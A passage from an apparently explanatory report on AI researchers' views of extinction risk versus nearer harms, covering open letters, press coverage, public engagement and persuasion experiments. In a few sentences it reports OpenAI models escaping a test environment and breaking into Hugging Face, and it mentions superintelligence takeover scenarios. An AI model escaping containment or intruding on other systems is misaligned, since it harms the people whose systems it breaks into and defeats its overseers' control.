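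By this count, extinction has not crowded out other safety research. But the count covers papers, not money, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh completed their search on 1 November 2023, only months after extinction became a prominent public subject, which is too soon for research to have changed direction. The result also depends on how they chose papers. They searched for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", which would find a great deal of ordinary engineering. They acknowledge that the review only partly covered papers without peer review and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where some communities discuss AI safety.

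This may be why O'Donovan and colleagues describe the field so differently. They write that the emerging science of AI safety has prioritized existential and speculative risks. By "AI safety" they mean a particular community of researchers who use that name for their work, whereas Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include anyone who tries to make AI safer.

The UK House of Lords has accepted at least part of the distraction argument. Peers called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although they also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. Their warning is not evidence that distraction had taken place. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone and have passed dozens of them. The warnings of 2023 therefore did not stop states from legislating on AI, but the number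 of bills doesn't show which harms they addressed or what legislators would have done without the warnings.

### Attempts to join the two agendas

Some researchers reject the division between extinction and nearer harms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda written before extinction became a common topic in the field, noted that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and described this as an opportunity for collaboration. It also acknowledged neglecting many social issues that do not threaten human survival. This is a small example of the loss of attention critics worry about, although one agenda can hardly cover everything.

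*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI could affect human survival without reaching human level, because current systems could worsen other known threats to humanity or help people deal with them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions. On her account, work on present harms can also reduce existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual damage but think it is unlikely to end in an existential catastrophe.

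Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give three reasons against equating the field of AI safety with existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. The public may conclude that AI safety is only about doomsday. And people who doubt the predictions may resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead propose treating AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Aircraft engineers, for example, use the same habits of testing and monitoring to guard against both ordinary faults and disasters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that some technical problems also matter for both present harms and existential risk. Spam filters and much more powerful AI systems both need to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. They do not want researchers to stop studying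 existential risk, and hope that a broader field would bring new perspectives to it.

The response to California's 2024 AI safety bill gives their third reason some support. Narayanan and Kapoor report that sceptics of catastrophic risk formed a camp largely in opposition to the bill. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others thought the government was overstepping its authority because of fears they did not share.

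### Where the same safeguards serve both

The claim that one set of safeguards addresses both extinction risk and nearer harms is partly true, and Narayanan and Kapoor have done the most to show where it fails. They group policies that would make society more resilient to AI into four categories, and think three of them would help however AI develops. Policies in those three include a stronger free press, transparency requirements for developers, early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. People who fear extinction and people who fear biased software could support all of these without agreeing about the future.

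The fourth category includes open releases of AI models and wide access to AI for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but concede that they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. People who fear extinction often want the opposite, such as licences for the most powerful systems. No compromise can fully satisfy both sides, so the choice of framing matters. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth category cautiously and preparing to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

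In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the US federal government had taken no concrete steps on any of them. They blamed this on a federal government in which too many people can block a decision, not on talk of extinction.

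## How do researchers use the press and open letters?

AI researchers have often tried to reach governments and the public through joint statements. Six such statements since 2015 differ in what the signatories wanted and how they tried to persuade people.

| Statement | Date | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, research letter | January 2015 | Research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Over 70 at first, later 11,251 |
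| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 at first |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement | May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Over 350 at first |
| British Computer Society, reply | July 2023 | Recognition of AI as a force for good | Over 1,300 |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | October 2025 | A prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public accepts it | Over 700 at first, later almost 65,000 |
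| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 within a week |

### From a research agenda to a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published its first open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories wanted research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which was mild enough wording that people who disagreed about the danger could all accept it. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice about the letter from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among the first to sign, along with Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who were more concerned with nearer dangers.

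Within days, the letter attracted a $10 million donation for research grants from Elon Musk, who had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

In March 2023 FLI instead proposed a policy in an open letter, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that the early signatories included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that the letter described laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported the letter because he thought companies were irresponsible and regulation was lacking, according to VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*.

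Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that FLI cited 12 pieces of research in the letter and that some of the researchers objected. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a formal reply criticizing it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* adds that they agreed with some of FLI's proposals but thought the letter's fearmongering overshadowed them. FLI also had to start verifying signatures after publishing the letter, and no leading company adopted the pause.

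*Why They're Worried*, an interview study of 37 people who signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, found that many neither expected nor favoured a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. They agreed that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to hurry regulators or correct public misconceptions about AI. The number of signatures therefore does not measure support for a pause or fear of extinction.

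### One sentence, and a reply

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement on AI risk was a single sentence, so journalists had no milder passage to quote. It also didn't say what anyone should do about the risk, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and continue building more powerful systems.

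The British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, organised a reply that July. Its signatories rejected the idea that AI was an existential threat and said it would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about developing and using it. That condition is compatible with extensive regulation, so the signatories disputed the scale of the danger more than the need for rules.

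The reply had several times as many signatures as the extinction statement had at its launch, but this is weak evidence of which view was more common. Nobody knows how many people each organisation approached, and people who disagreed with a letter could only show it by signing another.

### Prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought the widest possible coalition for its October 2025 statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio beside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety (*AI Safety Newsletter 65*). According to FLI, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

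The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which FLI defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Russell, who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. But AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) presented it as a call to end development.

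AFP's reading may be closer to what would happen in practice. The prohibition could last indefinitely, because researchers disagree widely about the risk and the statement does not specify who would decide when they had reached a consensus.

FLI released a poll of Americans at the same time. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an AI researcher at MIT, summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for FLI's position.

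### The insiders' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The signatories, who all worked at AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that AI might soon do the work of AI researchers, and that progress would then be too fast for people to understand or control the results.

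The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, but so did a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so not all the signers were researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

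The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces figures for the share of each company's staff who signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Some employees may never have seen the letter, so not signing didn't necessarily mean they opposed it. The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number.

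The organisers secured senior names partly by limiting what signatories had to endorse. thezvi notes that they separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. The signatories' views on a slowdown still varied widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI deliberately could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

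Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter soft-pedalling and objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of AI models breaking out of test environments, while signatories would mean machines replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it as a compromise needed to get so many people to sign.

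Vague wording also let journalists supply their own meaning. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the signatories had asked only for the means to slow it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

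Other critics suspected the signatories' motives. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists accusations of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. It also reports the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

The signatories answer that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. The answer is only partly convincing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced his company to pause its training, so one company can evidently stop for a while, though a long slowdown would hurt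 it far more.

Signatories also used the letters to communicate with each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Employees of Google and OpenAI had the same aim in another 2026 letter, about military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

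The texts of the 2023 extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and "Pacing the Frontier" do not mention jobs, although most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. Job loss may be a poor subject for this kind of letter, because employers, tax authorities and welfare systems, rather than AI laboratories, would have to provide much of the remedy.

### A resignation and a number

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, both of Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In September they were much blunter.

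Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing" to sound sensible in public but express fear in private, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. His claim contradicts the common suspicion that insiders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. "Pacing the Frontier" offers him some support, since several signatories expressed much more alarm in their comments than in the statement they signed.

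Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he had no financial reason to make the company sound powerful. This is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He told interviewers that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win might lead it to do.

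Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he thought current models were not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions. Coxon, too, told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now".

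A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, gave Hubinger's estimate without its caveats.

Hubinger's estimate is also less typical of the field than it looks. It resembles the latest median from AI Impacts, but it was higher and covered only extinction within ten years.

Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is harder to check. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. But Marks and Hubinger both specialise in safety, and safety researchers were by far the most worried group in Field's study. No published survey appears to have asked the staff of AI companies for their estimates.

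Many researchers remained hopeful. In the small Cybernews poll taken three weeks later, more respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run than bad.

### How comments reach the news

Few researchers have an audience like Coxon's. Most reach the public through press officers, who help to decide which of them journalists hear from.

In Britain, the Science Media Centre collects expert comments on forthcoming stories and sends them to journalists, who can quote them without finding experts themselves. Its *expert reaction to Public Attitudes to Science 2025* contains comments from ten people on the national survey of attitudes to science, published on 20 January 2026. The centre also held a briefing and listed the experts' declared interests.

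Eight of the ten spoke for an organisation, such as the Royal Society or the research charity Wellcome. The survey was about science in general and none of the ten was an AI researcher, but two talked about AI. Paul Nurse, the Royal Society's president, said that technologies like AI were leaving people confused and worried. Til Wykes, a clinical psychologist, wanted safeguards on AI software that people use for help with their mental health. The system is quick and makes experts' interests visible, but it favours people who can comment at short notice and are backed by an institution.

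University press offices turn research papers into press releases, usually with the researcher's approval, and a release's short title can change the paper's emphasis. The University of Zurich titled its release on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The title describes how participants felt, but readers could take it as a finding about the risks themselves.

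Companies have more reason to control what their researchers disclose. They commonly review papers and interviews in advance, and employment contracts protect confidential information. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and let staff criticise them openly. They also asked companies to protect people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

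Some researchers were still cautious two years later. On its first day, "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have feared hostility online more than they feared their employers. Other signatories added that they were not speaking for their companies, as Marks did in September.

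### Do a few voices drown out the rest?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI, and urge journalists and policymakers to seek more diverse views. Their survey shows that researchers' concerns vary, but it did not measure who appears in the news.

Other evidence supports the first part of their argument. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed British news about AI in 2018 and found that about a third of sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. That was four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed.

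Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, studied *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. More than 60 reporters and editors helped choose them from a few hundred candidates. The list included 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders, while only 19% of those listed worked in academia, a far smaller share than in the UCL survey. The list shows whom journalists consider influential, which is probably related to, but not the same as, whom they quote each day.

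Moreira and colleagues then compared what these people had told *Time* with the views of 330 US adults. The views of academics and people who were not billionaires were closer to the public's than those of the others on the list. Quoting more university researchers might therefore bring coverage closer to what the public thinks. The public emphasised the fear that AI will escape human control, while the people on the list emphasised regulation, so the study does not suggest that prominent people are the main source of that fear. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the people on the list emphasised regulation to draw attention away from making money, but they did not test this.

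Prominent voices such as Hinton and Amodei are not typical of the field in their priorities, since few researchers rank extinction as their top concern. Their belief that the risk is substantial is much more typical, judging by AI Impacts' surveys.

The best argument for listening to company researchers is that they see things others cannot. By July 2026, Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier" that he no longer wrote code himself and that Claude, the company's AI model, ran his experiments from high-level instructions. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype that academics could not have studied. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that company secrecy could make researchers' voices harder to hear as AI research moves out of universities.

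This knowledge gives insiders an advantage in judging what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. Their advantage is much smaller in judging whether AI will kill everyone, which also depends on how governments and rival companies respond. Insiders also don't always notice a danger first. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

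Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, wanted companies to disclose more about how they train and use their most advanced systems, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without that information.

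## What say do researchers want the public to have?

UCL's 2024 survey found that AI researchers generally want the public to help decide how people use AI, but not what researchers study or build. This fits poorly with Jason Wolfe's case for disclosure, which assumes that the public will help steer how AI develops. People who fear job loss can still have a useful say once a system exists, because that is when employers decide whether to replace workers with it, but people who fear extinction want a say before anyone builds it.

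### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

"Public engagement" covers activities that give people very different amounts of influence. When researchers inform the public, they explain and people listen, as in a lecture, most press work or the education campaign that most of AAAI's respondents wanted. In January 2026, the Science Media Centre collected ten comments on the British survey of attitudes to science. Several of the contributors called for more openness or better storytelling, but none proposed letting the public share in decisions about research.

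Consulting means asking people for their views and leaving the decision to somebody else. The simplest method is a survey. In a deliberative exercise, such as a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population learns about a subject, discusses it and makes recommendations. These are better informed than survey answers, but the exercise is still consultation if the sponsor is free to ignore them. The public shares a decision only when its views help decide the outcome. Co-design, in which future users work with developers on a product, can come close to this.

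Surveys are the most common way of consulting the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed 30 studies, of which 14 were representative surveys, nine were deliberative and six used interviews or focus groups. Members of the public helped carry out the research in only one. According to the review, organisations that use participation as a tick-box exercise risk losing the public's trust.

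The other difference is when the public gets involved. Downstream engagement concerns how people use systems that already exist or are on their way. For example, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ran a public dialogue on using AI in public services. Its report, *AI and the Missions for Government*, describes what participants hoped and feared, and which features they thought a successful application would need. The government had already chosen its policy goals, which it calls missions, so participants discussed how AI could serve those goals.

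Upstream engagement concerns what researchers choose to study and build. In 2023 the organiser of a University of Edinburgh workshop called "Make Your Robot!" invited older people, people with disabilities and their families to make collages and discuss robots that might one day assist them. One question was whether they would be happy to have a robot in their homes at all. The answer is much easier to act on before a laboratory has spent years on a design. The organiser's collaborators in robotics laboratories said they were willing to involve potential users more in design. The workshop was meant to start that conversation, and the collaborators' willingness does not mean that any design has changed yet.

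### What UCL's researchers said

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation lists researchers' preference for downstream public involvement among the main findings of its survey. It also found that researchers hope AI will embody human values, yet take little notice of work in the social sciences. This limits what consultation can achieve, because social scientists run most of the surveys and dialogues that record the public's values, and a laboratory that ignores their work will not learn what people said.

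Hardly any researchers see the public's absence from these decisions as the main problem with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers about researchers' single greatest worry and put 0.1%, or about four people, under "participation". One of them complained that developers deploy AI without asking the general public. About 200 people named the public's poor understanding of AI. These numbers don't show how many researchers support public involvement, since a researcher could favour it as a remedy for bias or misuse and name one of those as the greatest worry.

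Researchers were more willing to accept responsibility than to share control. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers have often blamed a technology's effects on its users. The public also seems to hold creators responsible. In an international consultation on robotics, more than 75% of participants wanted engineers and robot designers to be accountable for what they create, according to Robotics & Innovation's *Paranoid about androids*.

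Researchers can, however, accept responsibility for AI's effects without wanting to share control over its design. O'Donovan and colleagues also see some evidence that researchers believe in a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for their research and the rest of society answers for how people use the results. That belief would explain why researchers want the public involved downstream, but it is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds who accept responsibility for real-world effects. Some respondents may have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies rather than themselves.

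The UCL centre found that researchers and the public disagree about who should keep AI use safe. They can disagree on this even if both want developers to answer for harm, because ensuring safe use is a different job from paying for damage afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's review found that the public consistently wants independent regulation with "teeth" and trusts private industry less than others to develop and regulate AI.

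Researchers do care about what AI research gets done and who decides. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and researchers were much more enthusiastic about government funding for AI in health and education than for military AI. But their objection to companies' influence does not mean they want to give some of it to the public.

### What roboticists learned from meeting the public

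Robotics researchers began meeting the public long before the current dispute about AI. *Oh Yes, Robots! People Like Robots; the Robot People Should do Something* (Wilkinson, Bultitude and Dawson, 2011) draws on 24 interviews with organisers and speakers at 11 British robotics events in 2007 and 2008, which included lectures, museum exhibits, a summer school and a pub discussion. The project's report, *Talking Robots* (2008), by the Science Communication Unit at the University of the West of England, also covers interviews with 33 audience members.

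The article's title comes from a speaker who said that whenever her department felt it should do something for the public, everyone suggested the robot people. She agreed that robots draw an audience more easily than most subjects, but thought it unfair that the same colleagues always had to do the work.

Some speakers took part as part of their job or for their CV, and one enjoyed performing and thought of every lecture as "a gig". Speakers also hinted that the country needed more students and a more scientifically literate population. The reason closest to real dialogue was that questions from outsiders could make speakers examine their own assumptions. Speakers who hope for this want to learn from the audience, but still expect to decide alone how to use what they learn.

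Organisers and speakers thought that many people got their idea of a robot from science fiction. They used this interest in science fiction to attract people, and some then tried to correct their idea of robots. The organiser of a museum exhibit said that visitors expected something like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, only clumsier, even though they already owned robots such as dishwashers and video recorders. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that humanoid servants will arrive soon.

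Some worries remain once people know what robots look like. At one exhibition, a robotic teddy bear made visitors uneasy about letting machines provide care. Audiences also asked what happens to people whose work a robot takes over. One speaker recalled a school visit where a girl said that her father worked in a factory and that the speaker was trying to put him out of work. Speakers shared some of the deeper concerns, such as who is responsible for a robot's choices. Military uses caused speakers the most discomfort, yet exhibits and discussions gave them little prominence, which the Science Communication Unit interpreted as reluctance to emphasise them.

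The events had little visible influence on research. Many audience members had not considered that anyone might want their views, and speakers doubted that scientists or policymakers listened much. One woman quoted in *Younger people have like more of an imagination, no offence*, an article on the audience interviews, wanted a lecture to be "a two way thing". She said that organisers allowed only about half a dozen questions in case the speaker got tired. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that people in robotics had adopted the language of engagement, but that practical and conceptual obstacles still limited how much engagement took place.

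The study is small and old, and people who go to a robotics lecture in their free time are probably more interested in the subject than most. But the pattern resembles UCL's 2024 finding that researchers welcomed the public's questions without expecting the answers to change what they built.

### The People's Panel and what came of it

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety, mainly for governments, companies and experts. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, organised a People's Panel on AI alongside it. Members of the public followed the week's debates, questioned what they heard and agreed recommendations. On 17 November, about two weeks after the summit ended, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) announced the facilitators' full account of the reasoning behind the recommendations.

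The panel's main achievement was to show that such an exercise could work. On that basis, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* argues that future summits and conferences should include similar groups that can observe and publicly review decisions about AI. Three of the panel's members later took part in a session with more than 40 business representatives.

Some members also joined the public advisory panel of Public Voices in AI, a project funded by Responsible AI UK that ran from 2024 to 2025. Others on the panel had attended Royal Academy of Engineering events. UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public* lists the project's partners as UCL, Elgon Social Research, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Sheffield. The partners reviewed what was already known about public views and tried to fill the gaps.

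In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), panel members write that they are still not technology experts, but that they are experts in their own lives. They want the public's experience to guide how AI is "built and used". Most of UCL's researchers disagree with them about the public guiding how AI is built.

The panel's influence is clearest on the project itself. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* describes how the team, on the panel's advice, presented its review of evidence as an online comic by a young working-class illustrator from Plymouth. That probably made the findings easier to read, but it did not change any AI system or law. The same project included UCL's survey of AI researchers, so it gathered the views of both groups, but the survey did not bring researchers and the panel together.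 AI researchers had a more direct part in the Cambridge dialogue, since Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, was one of the two people who introduced the report.

Government dialogues come with no promise of action either. Ipsos ran one on the skills people will need for AI, with support from Britain's technology ministry. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) state in *AI Skills for Life and Work* that their findings and recommendations do not represent government policy. This is a normal disclaimer for commissioned research, but it means ministers need not explain why they rejected a recommendation.

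The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanently funded citizens' assembly on AI, with members picked at random to reflect the population. The article cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent assembly could follow up on its own recommendations, which a panel that meets for one week cannot do. It would still only advise, unless the government agreed in advance to respond.

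### Should the public come in earlier?

The best argument for upstream involvement is that developers choose a system's training data, its purpose and whether to build it at all before anyone uses it, so rules on use come too late to change these choices. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Communications of the ACM that people's expectations matter at every stage, starting with decisions about training data. Most of UCL's researchers wanted limits on that data too, so the public and researchers might agree on more upstream questions than researchers expect.

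One objection is that the public lacks the expertise. Some members of the public share this doubt, and one person at the robotics events was uncomfortable with people making decisions "in the absence of knowledge". The objection is strong for technical questions, such as how likely a new model is to escape its operators' control. But a citizens' jury can judge how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, and computer scientists have no special authority on that question. Members of a Citizens' Biometrics Council made such judgments. One had little objection to a bank identifying customers by their bodies but worried about the police doing the same to people in the street.

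A more practical problem is that good deliberation is slow and expensive. Ipsos worked on the skills project from November 2023 to March 2025, and the report came out in January 2026. In 26 months AI can change so much that participants' answers no longer fit the technology. A standing assembly would save some of that time, because nobody would have to recruit a new group for each question. Researchers are also less attached to speed than their companies' release schedules suggest. Tech Brew reports that four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed might not wait for a citizens' assembly, but many of them would not object in principle to a delay.

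Commercial secrecy is the hardest obstacle to giving the public a say, because people can't help make decisions about a project they don't know exists. Companies build the most capable systems and have commercial reasons to keep their plans private. Communications of the ACM suggests that public opinion may matter to companies only through whether people like and use their products, in which case the public would have influence only after a product is released. A citizens' jury could discuss general limits without seeing trade secrets, but it would need a regulator or a law to make companies follow its advice.

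Publicly funded research is an easier place to start. Ministers already decide how much to spend on medical or military AI, and they could ask a citizens' assembly the same funding questions that UCL asked researchers. This would not affect the most powerful systems, but it would test whether involving the public early produces useful advice.

Not everyone wants to take part in decisions about science and technology. The article on robotics audiences cites a 2010 European survey in which only 29% agreed that such decisions should take account of public opinion through consultation. Some audience members said they were too old, or not interested enough, to influence policy. Random selection with payment for people's time would reach more of them than an open invitation, though a majority is unlikely to volunteer.

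Some prominent researchers want to give the public far more power than UCL's respondents would. The October 2025 superintelligence statement, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, would in effect give the public a veto over an entire line of research by making strong public support a condition. The statement did not specify how to measure that support. A poll would be quick, but answers about extinction change greatly with the wording of the question. A citizens' assembly would give a more considered answer, but a few dozen people can hardly consent for a country, let alone the world.

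## Do researchers' warnings change what the public believes?

The October 2025 superintelligence statement listed public support as a condition for development, which gives researchers who fear extinction a strong reason to persuade people. In experiments, people who read or watch a warning about extinction usually rate the risk higher immediately afterwards, but nobody appears to have checked whether the effect lasts a month. Polls from around the time of the September 2026 warnings show at most a small shift.

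Researchers' warnings could change whether people believe in the danger, how high they rank it among their concerns, or what they want governments and companies to do about it. The evidence differs for each.

### Showing people the news

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for more awareness of such risks. In December 2022 Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions, saw one news item about AI and extinction, and answered the questions again. The three videos and seven articles included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and pieces from Dutch newspapers.

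On average, participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next century at 13.5% before seeing an item and 20.3% afterwards. Georgiadis also asked them to rank events that could cause human extinction, and 40% moved AI up their list or added it. The share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item.

Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted. Otto says about half of such effects persisted in previous research, but nobody has checked this for these news items. The study also had no control group, and some participants may have guessed that the survey team expected a higher number the second time. In a comment on the summary, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's American members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

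In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a mean estimate of 16.2%, for a broader question that included permanent disempowerment. Georgiadis's participants started below that mean and ended above it, so the result does not mean that the news items brought the public closer to researchers' views.

Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven groups of 50 Americans, and every item raised the average estimate, by between about 4 and 11 points. Before seeing anything, 12.3% of participants named AI among three likely causes of extinction, up from 6.9% in December 2022. Only the December sample included Dutch people, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Still, the group attributes the rise to the news coverage that followed ChatGPT's release, and that is the likeliest reason.

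### Fear, hope and a control group

Johanna, who posted the results of a University of Oxford master's dissertation under a first name only, ran a stronger test. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three said future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One covered only the risks, another stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

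The fearful article raised belief in the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and a third as many as in the control group rated it extremely low. But readers found this article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

All three articles made people more likely to want a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article raised support the most, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Readers were more likely to support regulation if they thought it would work. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. Fear is probably more effective for convincing people that the danger is extreme, but explaining what a regulator could achieve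 may build support for one just as well.

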